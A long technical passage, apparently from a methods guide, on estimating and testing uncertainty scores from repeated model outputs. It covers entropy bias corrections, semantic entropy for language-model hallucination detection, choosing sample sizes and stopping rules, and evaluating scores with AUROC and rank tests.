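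Chao-Shen can hurt the ranking more, because it can score a 4-1 split as more uncertain than a 3-2 split. With two classes and five outputs, it estimates 0.79 nats for the 4-1 split and 0.71 for the 3-2 split, because the 4-1 split contains a label that appears once. In the earlier example, where the less likely label has a share of 0.05 on right items and 0.3 on wrong ones, Chao-Shen reduces the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.76. Capping both estimates at $\ln 2$ makes the two splits tie and gives an AUROC of 0.80.

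Accurate values matter for other purposes, such as comparing the mean entropies of two classifiers or checking an error rate against the Hellman-Raviv bound. They also matter when items have different numbers of usable outputs, although a correction may not help much. For two labels with true shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the Miller-Madow correction only reduces the gap between the average entropy estimates from four and five outputs from 0.03 nats to 0.02. Using the same number of usable outputs for every item avoids the problem.

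### Three methods for language models

For semantic entropy, nobody knows in advance how many meanings a model's answers could have. Three recent methods estimate what the sample missed.

#### A Bayesian estimate

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* starts from a Dirichlet prior but averages the entropy over all the sets of shares that the counts leave plausible. If there are $K$ meanings, the average is

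$$\psi(N+Ka+1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{y_k+a}{N+Ka}\,\psi(y_k+a+1),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. For counts of 3, 1 and 1 and $a = 1$, this gives 0.93 nats if there are three meanings, 1.13 if there are four and 1.30 if there are five. The method learns from separate training questions how common each number of meanings is, discards the numbers smaller than the count already observed, and averages over the rest. If three, four and five were equally common, the estimate would be 1.12.

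The method also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. If the different texts generated with one meaning have a combined probability of 0.9, the method rules out every distribution that gives that meaning less than 0.9. Even one output is therefore informative, and the method can give different scores to two questions with unanimous answers, which plug-in entropy cannot do.

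The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B on questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the arithmetic set SVAMP. Each combination of model and question set had 200 questions for learning the prior and 800 for the test. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the AUROC with two outputs was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for plug-in semantic entropy. With five outputs, it was 0.78, compared with 0.76.

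With two outputs, the gain must come from the answer probabilities rather than from correcting the counts. Two answers either have the same meaning or not, so any estimate based on counts alone gives one score to matching pairs and another to the rest. All such estimates have the same AUROC as long as the non-matching pairs score higher. Users of closed models may be unable to get the answer probabilities. The paper also claims better estimates of semantic entropy, but these were evaluated by AUROC and never compared with reference values. The results are therefore good evidence of better detection, but not of more accurate entropy estimates.

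#### The number of distinct meanings

McCabe and colleagues turn the Good-Turing idea into an estimate of how many meanings exist. If $m$ meanings appear in $N$ outputs, the estimate is

$$\frac{mN}{N-f_1},$$

which is $3 \times 5/3 = 5$ for counts of 3, 1 and 1. They compare it with a second estimate, which treats the outputs as points in a network, links them by the probability that one implies the other, and measures how many separate groups the network contains. Their "hybrid" method takes the larger of the two, or the network estimate alone if every output has a different meaning. It then replaces the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula with $m$ divided by this number.

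In the example, the coverage is still 3/5, and the result is still 1.49 nats because the network estimate cannot exceed the number of outputs. The hybrid differs from Chao-Shen mainly when few or no meanings appear exactly once. When the outputs split 3-2 between two meanings, Good-Turing estimates that none are missing, but the network estimate may still exceed two if the answers within a group match imperfectly.

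The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten outputs, measured against the 100-output reference and averaged over the five models. POTATO is a small set of questions with many acceptable answers.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

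The hybrid entropy estimate had the lowest error in all twenty combinations of model and question set, and on average it halved the plug-in estimate's error. It also ranked first among the entropy estimates at detecting wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked the methods by how often one method's AUROC beat another's, so the ranking does not show the size of the gain. When used directly as scores, the network and hybrid estimates of the number of meanings both ranked above every entropy estimate, including the hybrid one.

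#### SENECA

SENECA, by McCabe and Huang, replaces the Good-Turing estimate of the missing probability. It looks for a value $M$ that agrees with its own consequences. Suppose a share $M$ is missing and divides evenly among $u$ unseen labels. The observed labels then have shares of $(1-M)\hat p_k$, and the probability that a new set of $N$ outputs would miss is, on average,

$$(1-M)\sum_{k\ \text{observed}}\hat p_k\bigl(1-(1-M)\hat p_k\bigr)^N + M\left(1-\frac{M}{u}\right)^N.$$

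SENECA finds the $M$ for which this expression equals $M$, and uses $1-M$ as the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula. It calculates $u$ from a separate estimate of the number of labels, and keeps $u$ within limits that guarantee a single solution for $M$. For counts of 3, 1 and 1 with two unseen labels, the missing share $M$ is 0.29, compared with 0.40 from Good-Turing, and the entropy is 1.42 nats.

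McCabe and Huang simulated ten outputs from each of 72 known distributions. This table averages their root-mean-squared errors over the eight families of distribution.

| Estimator | 2 to 10 labels | 20 to 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| James-Stein | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| SENECA | 0.28 | 0.52 |

SENECA is clearly better only when there are more labels than outputs. James-Stein did poorly in that case, although it was among the best methods in Hausser and Strimmer's simulations, even with 10 outputs and 1,000 classes. It probably did worse because McCabe and Huang treated the number of labels as unknown, so it could not shrink towards an even split over the full list. Their result applies more to free text than to a classifier with fixed labels.

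McCabe and Huang then used the estimators to detect wrong answers from five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters on six question sets. SENECA, James-Stein, Chao-Shen and two other corrected estimators all had a higher combined AUROC than plug-in semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by at most about 0.00055. James-Stein's error was twice SENECA's in the simulations with many labels, yet the two detected wrong answers almost equally well. The network estimate of the number of meanings came first overall, although it does not measure entropy, and a variant of SENECA that uses this estimate came third. McCabe and Huang acknowledge that detecting errors is a ranking task, which does not strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

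### Two cases of correction in use

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, checked whether small-sample bias had affected a result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked through 300 school arithmetic problems in written steps. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions and computed the entropy of their final answers. The model's answer was right 68.8% of the time when the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next, and 46.8% of the time otherwise. Zhao reports that the finding holds after Miller-Madow correction.

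That check could hardly have failed, because the correction preserves the order of the seven patterns that five outputs can form. The patterns' entropies differ by at least 0.1 nats, so the direction of every change stays the same. The exceptions involve steps with fewer than five usable completions, which occur because Zhao discarded completions without a readable number. For example, going from a 2-2-1 split of five answers to a 2-1-1 split of four is a small fall in plug-in entropy but a small rise after correction. Zhao's repetition of the experiment with three and ten completions per step is better evidence, because it could have changed the order. The gap in accuracy was 22.5 percentage points with three completions and 21.2 with ten, close to the original 21.9.

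The correction had a far larger effect in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026). A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each one. The paper measures the mutual information between an input's region and its class, which the plug-in method overestimates. For $R$ observed regions, Miller-Madow therefore subtracts

$$\frac{(R-1)(K-1)}{2N},$$

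where $N$ is now the number of inputs. When there were fewer than 0.05 regions per input, the correction averaged 0.08 nats, less than the variation between repeated trainings. With more than 0.3 regions per input, the average corrected value was −0.80 nats and the lowest was −2.20, although mutual information cannot be negative.

These values result from the formula. One network put 10,000 images of digits into as many as 9,997 regions. With ten classes, the correction then subtracts 4.5 nats from a quantity that cannot exceed 2.30 nats. The correction is based on every possible combination of region and digit, nearly 100,000 in all, but 10,000 images can fill at most 10,000 of them.

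Chao-Shen and two other corrections gave plausible values, but these were no more useful than the plug-in estimate. With more than 0.9 regions per input, the corrected values stayed within 0.05 nats of the maximum, as the plug-in estimate did. Checking whether the plug-in values were stable between trainings did not reveal the problem either, because they varied least where their bias was greatest.

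A user who measures how much the prompt affects a label can make the same mistake. Suppose ten prompts each produce one output, nine with label A and one with label B. The plug-in mutual information is 0.33 nats, equal to the entropy of the labels, because a single output per prompt shows no variation within prompts. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts $9 \times 1/20 = 0.45$ and leaves −0.12. No correction can separate the effect of the prompt from random variation in these data, so the user needs several outputs per prompt.

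### Options for the variation ratio

Miller-Madow and Chao-Shen correct the entropy without providing a matching set of label shares, so they cannot be used to correct the variation ratio. Pseudo-counts and James-Stein shrinkage provide corrected shares, and subtracting the largest share from one gives a corrected variation ratio. This table gives the average corrected ratio for two classes and five outputs.

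| True variation ratio | Plug-in | Pseudo-count of 1/2 | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Both corrections help with nearly even splits but overestimate the variation of items with a clear majority, where the plug-in value was already accurate. With equal pseudo-counts and the same $N$ for every item, the corrected ratio is

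$$\frac{N\,\widehat{\mathrm{VR}} + (K-1)a}{N+Ka}.$$

This is a straight-line function of the original, so it leaves the AUROC exactly as it was.

The jackknife does not help here either. It returns the original variation ratio whenever one label is strictly the most common, so the example stays at 0.4. When two labels tie, it can overshoot badly. It raises the ratio for a 2-2-1 split from 0.6 to 1.0, a value no distribution can have.

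Measuring disagreement with a separately chosen label works better. The variation ratio is too low because the same outputs are used both to choose the modal label and to measure agreement with it. If the label comes from elsewhere, such as an ordinary run without dropout, the share of sampled outputs that disagree with it is unbiased at any $N$. For an evenly split item, this share averages 0.5 instead of 0.31. A system that returns the modal label can choose it from one set of outputs and measure disagreement on a fresh set.

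Another unbiased measure is the share of pairs of outputs that have different labels:

$$\frac{N}{N-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k^2\right).$$

If five sampled outputs split 3, 1 and 1 across three classes, seven of the ten pairs disagree, so the estimated disagreement rate is 0.7. The true rate, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, is a polynomial of degree two, so two outputs are enough to estimate it without bias. For a calibrated classifier, the average disagreement rate over items equals the error rate of single outputs. If 12% of pairs disagree but 20% of single outputs are wrong, and the test set is large enough to rule out chance, the classifier is overconfident. A small $N$ cannot explain the gap, because the estimate is unbiased for any $N \ge 2$.

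## Deciding how many outputs to sample

Even after bias correction, an estimate varies randomly from one set of outputs to the next. Only sampling more outputs reduces this variation, and each output takes time and money. The number needed depends on how the score will be used. Ranking items so that reviewers see the most doubtful first requires the fewest outputs, comparing each score with a fixed threshold requires more, and reporting the score as a measurement requires the most.

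### Ranking, flagging and reporting

If a label has a true share of $p$, its observed share among $N$ independent outputs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

When the true share $p$ is 0.2, the observed share typically differs from it by 0.18 with five outputs, 0.13 with ten, 0.09 with twenty and 0.04 with a hundred. Halving this difference takes four times as many outputs.

Estimating the variation ratio of a single two-class item with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 outputs if the less likely label has a share of 0.2, and about 100 if the split is nearly even. At a share of 0.2, estimating the entropy with a standard error of 0.05 nats takes about 120. An average over many items needs far fewer outputs per item, because the random errors largely cancel. Averaging does not remove bias, however, so sampling five outputs per item can leave the mean entropy of a thousand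 items about 0.1 nats too low. The share of output pairs with different labels is an unbiased measure, so a user who reports it can draw two outputs per item and use the remaining samples on more items.

With a fixed threshold, the user needs each score to fall on the correct side of it. The table shows how often a two-class item is flagged if the user flags every item with a variation ratio above 0.3.

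| Outputs per item | Flagged if the true ratio is 0.2 | Flagged if the true ratio is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 58% |
| 10 | 12% | 56% |
| 20 | 9% | 74% |
| 50 | 3% | 90% |

Going from five outputs to ten makes the last column slightly worse because a 7-3 split has a variation ratio of exactly 0.3, which equals the threshold and so is not flagged. No split of five outputs has a ratio of exactly 0.3. The threshold therefore has to be chosen for a particular $N$.

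Ranking can work with larger estimation errors, because an error matters only if it changes the order of two items. In the earlier example, where the less likely label had a share of 0.05 on correctly classified items and 0.3 on misclassified ones, ten outputs per item were enough for an AUROC of 0.94.

Users who have probability vectors need fewer runs for all three purposes. If a label's probability averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, averaging five vectors estimates that mean about as precisely as counting labels from 105 runs.

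### What identical outputs rule out

The standard-error formula fails when all the outputs agree. The observed share has to stand in for the unknown $p$, and a share of 1 gives a standard error of zero, even after a single output. Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, describe the same problem for class frequencies estimated from very little data. A single observation gives its class an estimated probability of 1 with no variance, which implies complete confidence about the next observation.

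The upper confidence limit mentioned earlier avoids this. If the other labels have a combined share of $q$, the chance that $N$ outputs all carry the same given label is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper limit on the share of other labels:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

| Identical outputs | Upper limit on the share of other labels |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
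| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |

The limit first falls below 5% at 59 outputs. For large $N$ it is close to $3/N$, which is easier to remember.

These limits are cautious, and the likely share of other labels is usually much lower. If there are two classes and every true share is equally plausible before sampling, the formula from Grefsrud and colleagues gives the other label an expected share of 14% after five identical outputs, 8% after ten and 5% after twenty. Even these figures are too high if the classifier rarely varies on most items.

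The limit applies only to disagreement, since all 59 identical labels may be wrong. The calculation also assumes independent runs. If a provider answered repeated requests with a stored reply, the 59 copies would count as one output.

### How results change with more outputs

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that, for language models that reason at length before answering, agreement between outputs was still becoming more useful at eight outputs, the most they tested. They ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. Their agreement score is the share of outputs that give the most common answer, so it has the same AUROC for finding errors as the variation ratio. They also asked each model to state its confidence, and averaged this with the agreement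 score.

| Questions | Agreement, 2 outputs | Agreement, 5 outputs | Agreement, 8 outputs | Agreement and stated confidence, 2 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Ties between right and wrong answers, which are common with two outputs, account for some of the early gain. Another part may arise because Del and colleagues judged the majority answer among the same outputs, and that answer can change as $N$ grows.

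The last column is more useful in practice because two outputs with stated confidence did better than eight without it in all three groups, and a single output in these experiments could run to 60,000 tokens. Extra outputs also improved results little where a model's errors hardly varied. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, increasing the number of outputs from two to eight raised the AUROC of agreement only from 0.570 to 0.597 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.671 to 0.767 for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

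The gains ended sooner for computer code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models from OpenAI and Google solve 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. For each problem, they compared one program, generated by always taking the most likely token, with one to ten randomly sampled programs. Another language model judged which programs would behave identically, and the entropy over these groups was the score. Since the first program stayed the same however many others were sampled, any change in AUROC came from the score alone.

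With five sampled programs, the AUROC was within 0.01 to 0.02 of its value with ten in most settings. On Python, most of the improvement came by the fourth sample. SQL results were noisier, with only 270 problems, and the share of samples that matched the first program was still improving at ten for some models. Grouping also takes much more computation as $N$ grows because the judge may have to compare every pair, which means up to 15 comparisons with five samples and 55 with ten.

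The judge's inconsistency can hide a gain this small. Bouchard and colleagues repeated the grouping ten times on subsets of 100 problems, shuffling the samples each time, and the AUROC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04. The variation would be smaller on the full sets, but a user with 100 test problems could easily mistake it for an effect of $N$.

In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and the computation required, using LLaVA-v1.5-13b on 3,000 questions about images from VQAv2, a standard dataset.

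| Outputs per question | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.849 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 0.873 | 3.48 |
| 50 | 0.876 | 8.38 |

Sampling fifty outputs instead of five took eight times as long and raised the AUROC by 0.009. These figures are for a score that combines the model's probabilities for its answers with the distances between its internal representations of them. That score can take many values even with two outputs, so the AUROC of scores based on label counts will probably need more outputs to level off.

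*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested several confidence scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with general-knowledge questions. AUROC barely changed as the number of sampled answers increased from 5 to 25. Calibration improved, but the gains began to level off after about ten answers.

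In their work, temperature mattered more than the number of answers. With ten answers per trivia question from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, counted semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.755 at temperature 1, 0.833 at temperature 0.5 and 0.849 at a temperature fitted on separate data. The answers being checked came from a deterministic run, so temperature affected only the score. This result is for a different model and question set, but trying two or three temperatures takes little compute compared with doubling the number of outputs on every item.

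### Why a flat curve can hide inaccurate scores

Most pairs of one wrong and one right prediction may settle into their final order after a few outputs, and the AUROC then hardly changes. Lau and colleagues prove a bound for their score that shows how this depends on the gap between two items. If the first item's expected score is higher by $\Delta$, the chance that $N$ outputs fail to rank it higher is at most

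$$4\exp\left(-\frac{N\Delta^2}{2L^2}\right),$$

where $L$ is a constant that depends on the score's settings. An item pair with half the gap needs four times as many outputs for the same guarantee. Pairs with a wide gap therefore settle quickly, while nearly tied pairs can take hundreds of outputs and add little to the AUROC in the meantime.

The guarantee helps only if the wrong prediction has a higher expected uncertainty score than the correct one. If the model repeats a wrong answer more consistently than it repeats a correct answer to another input, sampling more outputs makes it more likely that the wrong answer gets the lower score. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot detect such errors.

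AUROC can be high and have stopped improving while the scores for individual items are still imprecise. In the example with shares of 0.05 and 0.3, twenty outputs per item give an AUROC of 0.99, so further sampling can add at most 0.01. Yet the standard error for a wrong item is still 0.10, and its estimated variation ratio can easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Twenty outputs are therefore enough to rank these two groups, but not to tell a reviewer how unstable a particular prediction is.

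Curves of the average score have the same limitation. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) ran a network with dropout on brain scans from 236 patients. The network outlined each tumour and predicted its grade and two genetic features. They tried 10 to 100 passes in steps of ten, found that the average uncertainty levelled off at about 20 to 30, and used 30 in the rest of the study.

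Averaging over patients removes most of the random variation, so the curve mainly shows the bias. For mutual information, the bias is roughly $1/N$, or 10% with ten passes, 3% with thirty and 1% with a hundred, so the curve would look flat from about thirty passes. It would have the same shape whether or not each patient's score was stable.

Thirty passes may well be enough for individual patients too, since averaged vectors stabilize quickly. If a patient's predicted probability had a standard deviation of 0.1 between passes, the standard error of its mean over thirty passes would be 0.018. A patient close to the threshold could still be flagged in one set of passes and not in another, and finding out how often this happens would require comparing separate sets. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues also found that ensembles of five networks were about as useful as dropout for finding errors, so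 a number of outputs chosen for one source of randomness does not apply to another.

### Running a pilot

A pilot on the user's own items gives a better answer than any published figure. It needs one large pool of outputs per item, from which the user can imitate smaller budgets:

1. Choose a few hundred items that resemble those the classifier will meet in use, and fix the prediction to be tested for each one.
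2. Draw a pool of $M$ outputs per item, with the same model, prompt, temperature and output format as in use. With $M = 40$, 300 items take 12,000 outputs.
3. For each candidate $N$, pick $N$ outputs at random from every item's pool, without replacement, and compute the scores. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Plot the mean AUROC and the average score against $N$.
5. Split each pool at random into two separate sets of $N$, apply the intended threshold to both, and record the share of items that get a flag from only one set. Repeat this too, and plot the mean.

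Only the AUROC requires correct labels, so the user can include unlabelled items in the other two curves. If the system returns the modal label, the prediction also depends on the sampled outputs, so the user should recompute it for every subset, as Del and colleagues did.

Their experiments followed a similar plan, with a pool of ten outputs per question and random subsets of two, five and eight. The mean AUROC from such subsets is sound, because any $N$ outputs picked at random from the pool are as good as $N$ fresh ones. Its spread is too small, because the subsets overlap. Any two sets of eight from a pool of ten have at least six outputs in common. For a label's share on one item, repeated subsets show on average only a fraction

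$$1 - \frac{N}{M}$$

of the variance that fresh outputs would have. With eight from ten this is 20%, so the standard deviation is less than half its real size. With ten from a hundred it is 90%.

The two separate sets in step 5 avoid this problem because they share no outputs, but they require a pool of at least $2N$ outputs. Picking outputs with replacement does not solve the problem, because a subset may then contain the same output twice and will show too little disagreement.

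The spread between subsets also does not include variation from the choice of items. For gpt-oss-20b on 60 competition problems, the AUROC of agreement with eight outputs was 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.14, even though the subsets overlapped heavily. The model probably got so few of these problems wrong that a change in one or two scores shifted the AUROC substantially, and sampling more outputs cannot make up for a pilot with too few errors.

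If the scores are used to rank items, the user can stop at the $N$ where the further gain in AUROC no longer justifies more sampling. If they are compared with a fixed threshold, the share of changed flags matters more. When an item is flagged with probability $f$, two separate sets of outputs disagree about it with probability $2f(1-f)$. For an item with a true variation ratio of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3, the sets disagree 49% of the time with five outputs each, 38% with twenty and 17% with fifty. A pilot in which 10% of flags change at $N = 10$ may therefore contain many items whose flags rarely change and a few whose flags change almost half the time.

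For a reported average, the user can also estimate the value that unlimited outputs would give. The bias of mean entropy shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so twice the average at ten outputs minus the average at five should come close to that value. For items with label shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.380 nats at five outputs and 0.443 nats at ten. The calculation gives 0.51, and the true value is 0.50.

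### Stopping early on clear items

If every item gets the same number of outputs, most of the outputs go to items where the classifier hardly varies. Sequential sampling draws a few outputs first and continues only if they leave doubt. Suppose 10% of predictions are wrong, and the less likely of two labels again has a share of 0.05 when the prediction is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The table compares three fixed sample sizes with a rule that draws five outputs and adds fifteen if any of the five disagree. "Dissenting" outputs are those without the modal label.

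| Rule | Average outputs per item | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 outputs, flag if 2 or more dissent | 9 | 80% | 7.1% |
| 10 outputs, flag if 2 or more dissent | 10 | 85% | 8.6% |
| 5 outputs, 15 more if any disagree, flag if 3 or more of the 20 dissent | 9.3 | 82% | 4.7% |
| 20 outputs, flag if 3 or more dissent | 20 | 96% | 7.5% |

The sequential rule uses about as much compute as sampling nine outputs for every item, but it flags slightly more of the wrong predictions and a third fewer of the right ones. It still misses many errors that twenty outputs would catch. The first five outputs agree on 17% of the wrong predictions, and the rule samples no more outputs for those items. A larger first round would catch more of these errors but save less compute. The second round also adds delay, which may matter more than the compute saved if someone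 is waiting for the answer.

Stopping rules can also bias the scores. For an item with a true variation ratio of 0.2, the average estimate is 0.19 from five outputs and 0.20 from twenty, but 0.15 under the sequential rule, which stops at five outputs if they all agree and otherwise adds fifteen more. In a fixed sample of five, scores that are too high largely offset the zeros that occur when all five outputs agree by chance. The sequential rule keeps those zeros, but its extra outputs bring the high scores down towards the true value.

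Other rules err in the opposite direction. A user who stops at the first disagreement, or after ten outputs if there is none, gets 0.29 on average for the same item. Sampling that stops early always ends on a dissenting label, so that label is overrepresented.

A third common rule stops when one label is three outputs ahead of the other. It needs few outputs to choose the modal label, averaging 3.3 when the labels' shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and nine when the shares are equal. But with equal shares, the variation ratio averages only 0.24, compared with 0.36 from a fixed nine outputs, because sampling stops only when the sampled labels are uneven.

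The limit for identical outputs is equally easy to misuse. If a user keeps sampling until ten outputs in a row agree, that run is weak evidence, because a run of ten will eventually occur for any item. The calculation has to include every output drawn.

Sequential sampling can still be used for flagging, where the aim is to sort items rather than measure them. To compute averages or compare classifiers, the user can take the first five outputs of every item as a fixed sample. The user can also test the stopping rule on the pilot data without sampling more outputs, by shuffling each item's pool, taking the outputs in that order, and stopping where the rule would have stopped. Any threshold chosen this way applies only to scores collected under the same rule.

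## Testing whether the scores separate right from wrong predictions

After choosing a measure and a number of outputs, the user can test on labelled items whether wrong predictions tend to get higher scores than right ones. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the rule that produces the prediction, such as taking the modal label or the label from an ordinary run without dropout. The rule also has to cover ties for the modal label and replies with no readable label.
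2. Compare each prediction with the correct label and mark it right or wrong.
3. Compute a score for every item from the same number of outputs.
4. Compare the scores of the wrong predictions with those of the right ones.

The user should first fix the rule for choosing the final prediction, because changing it changes which items count as errors. With dropout, for example, the most common label across the sampled runs can be right on an item where the ordinary run without dropout is wrong, yet the variation ratio is the same whichever label is used as the prediction. The user should also test on items that were not used to choose the prompt, the temperature or the measure.

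### From ranks to AUROC

The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares two groups by the order of their values. The user ranks all the items together from the lowest score to the highest, gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy, and adds up the ranks of the wrong predictions. If there are $n_1$ wrong predictions with rank sum $R_1$, and $n_0$ right ones, the test statistic is

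$$U = R_1 - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}.$$

An item's rank is the number of items at or below it. Among themselves, the wrong items contribute $1 + 2 + \dots + n_1 = n_1(n_1+1)/2$ to the rank sum. Subtracting this leaves the number of pairs in which a wrong item scores above a right one, with each tie adding one half. There are $n_1 n_0$ such pairs in all, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}.$$

The table shows ten items with five outputs each, of which the classifier gets four wrong.

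| Variation ratio | Wrong items | Right items | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The wrong items have a rank sum of 3 + 6.5 + 9 + 9 = 27.5. Subtracting 10 gives $U = 17.5$, and dividing by 24 pairs gives an AUROC of 0.73.

If the scores were unrelated to errors, each of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten items would be equally likely to give the four wrong predictions. $U$ is at least 17.5 in 40 of these choices and at most 6.5, which is equally far from its expected value of 12, in another 25. The two-sided p-value is therefore 65/210 = 0.31, so these ten items provide no evidence that the score works.

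For larger sets, a normal approximation replaces the counting:

$$z = \left(\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{12\,n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0+1}}.$$

Ties make $U$ vary less than this formula assumes, and most statistical software corrects for them.

Formulas for $U$ differ in which pairs they count. *Intraday Seasonalities and Nonstationarity of Trading Volume in Financial Markets* computes one $U$ for each group and keeps the smaller. In the example, the smaller $U$ is 6.5, which would give an AUROC of 0.27 even though the score tends to rank errors above correct predictions. The user should therefore check which pairs the software counts.

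### What other tests measure

A t-test compares the mean scores of right and wrong predictions. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, shows how much its result can differ from the Mann-Whitney test's. He simulated pairs of skewed distributions with equal means and medians but standard deviations that differed by 10%. For one type of distribution, with 1,000 values in each group, the Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 99% of the simulations and the t-test in 5%. Both results were correct, because the means were equal but a random value from one group had a 56% chance of being lower than a random value from the other.

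Fagerland recommends t-tests for large medical studies because their readers usually want to compare means. Flagging depends on the order of the scores, so the Mann-Whitney test suits it better. In a two-class problem, the Mann-Whitney result also stays the same if the user replaces entropy with variation ratio, whereas the t-test result may change because the distances between scores change.

A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the "right" and "wrong" marks among the items and recomputes a statistic each time. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a value at least as extreme as the original, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's choice of statistic determines which differences the test can detect. Using AUROC gives a Mann-Whitney test, as in the count of 210 choices above. A test using the difference in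 means would have little power to distinguish groups that differ only in spread.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of right and wrong predictions. This gap equals the largest difference, in either direction, between the shares of wrong and right predictions that any single threshold would flag. Suppose every right prediction scores 0.2, while half of the wrong ones score 0 and half score 0.4. The means are equal and the AUROC is 0.5, but the gap is 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would catch half the errors without flagging any right predictions, so the test can detect a usable difference that AUROC misses. It can also give a small p-value when wrong predictions have lower scores than right ones.

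Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications*, used a language model to choose which part of a business system held the answer to a user's question. They gave it 179 questions in 15 wordings each, took the most common choice for each question as the prediction, and used its share as a measure of certainty. The predictions were 92.7% accurate, so about 13 were wrong. They relied on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to conclude that right and wrong predictions had different distributions of certainty, but gave no measure of how well the score separated them.

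In the worked examples, the most common choice made up less than 70% of the outputs for 12 of the 13 wrong predictions, but for only 19 of the 166 right ones. Together with the figures for other shares, these counts give an estimated AUROC of about 0.91, which is much more useful than the statement that the distributions differ. The outputs varied because the prompts were worded differently, so this estimate does not show how well the scores would work with repeated runs of one prompt.

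### Effect size and intervals

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. Suppose a classifier makes 2,000 errors on 20,000 items, and a score has an AUROC of 0.55 for detecting them. The formula above gives $z = 7.3$, and the p-value is about 2 in 10 trillion. Yet if the scores for right and wrong predictions are normally distributed with the same spread, flagging the 2,000 most uncertain items would catch about 260 errors, compared with 200 for a random selection of the same size.

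AUROC is itself a measure of effect size. Some papers report Cliff's $\delta$ instead, which is the probability that a random value from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. The two are related by

$$\delta = 2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1.$$

By a common convention, an absolute $\delta$ below 0.147 is negligible, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. Even a larger difference between groups may be of little use for predicting individual items. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) covers 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Labels varied more for sentences with words such as "not" or "most", a statistically significant difference with an absolute $\delta$ of 0.28. But a model that used 20 such features to predict which pairs would have above-median disagreement had an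 AUROC of only 0.606. Choi concludes that the features cannot identify the individual items on which people disagree.

A small test has the opposite problem, because a good AUROC may be very uncertain. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. With $A$ for the AUROC, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

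$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

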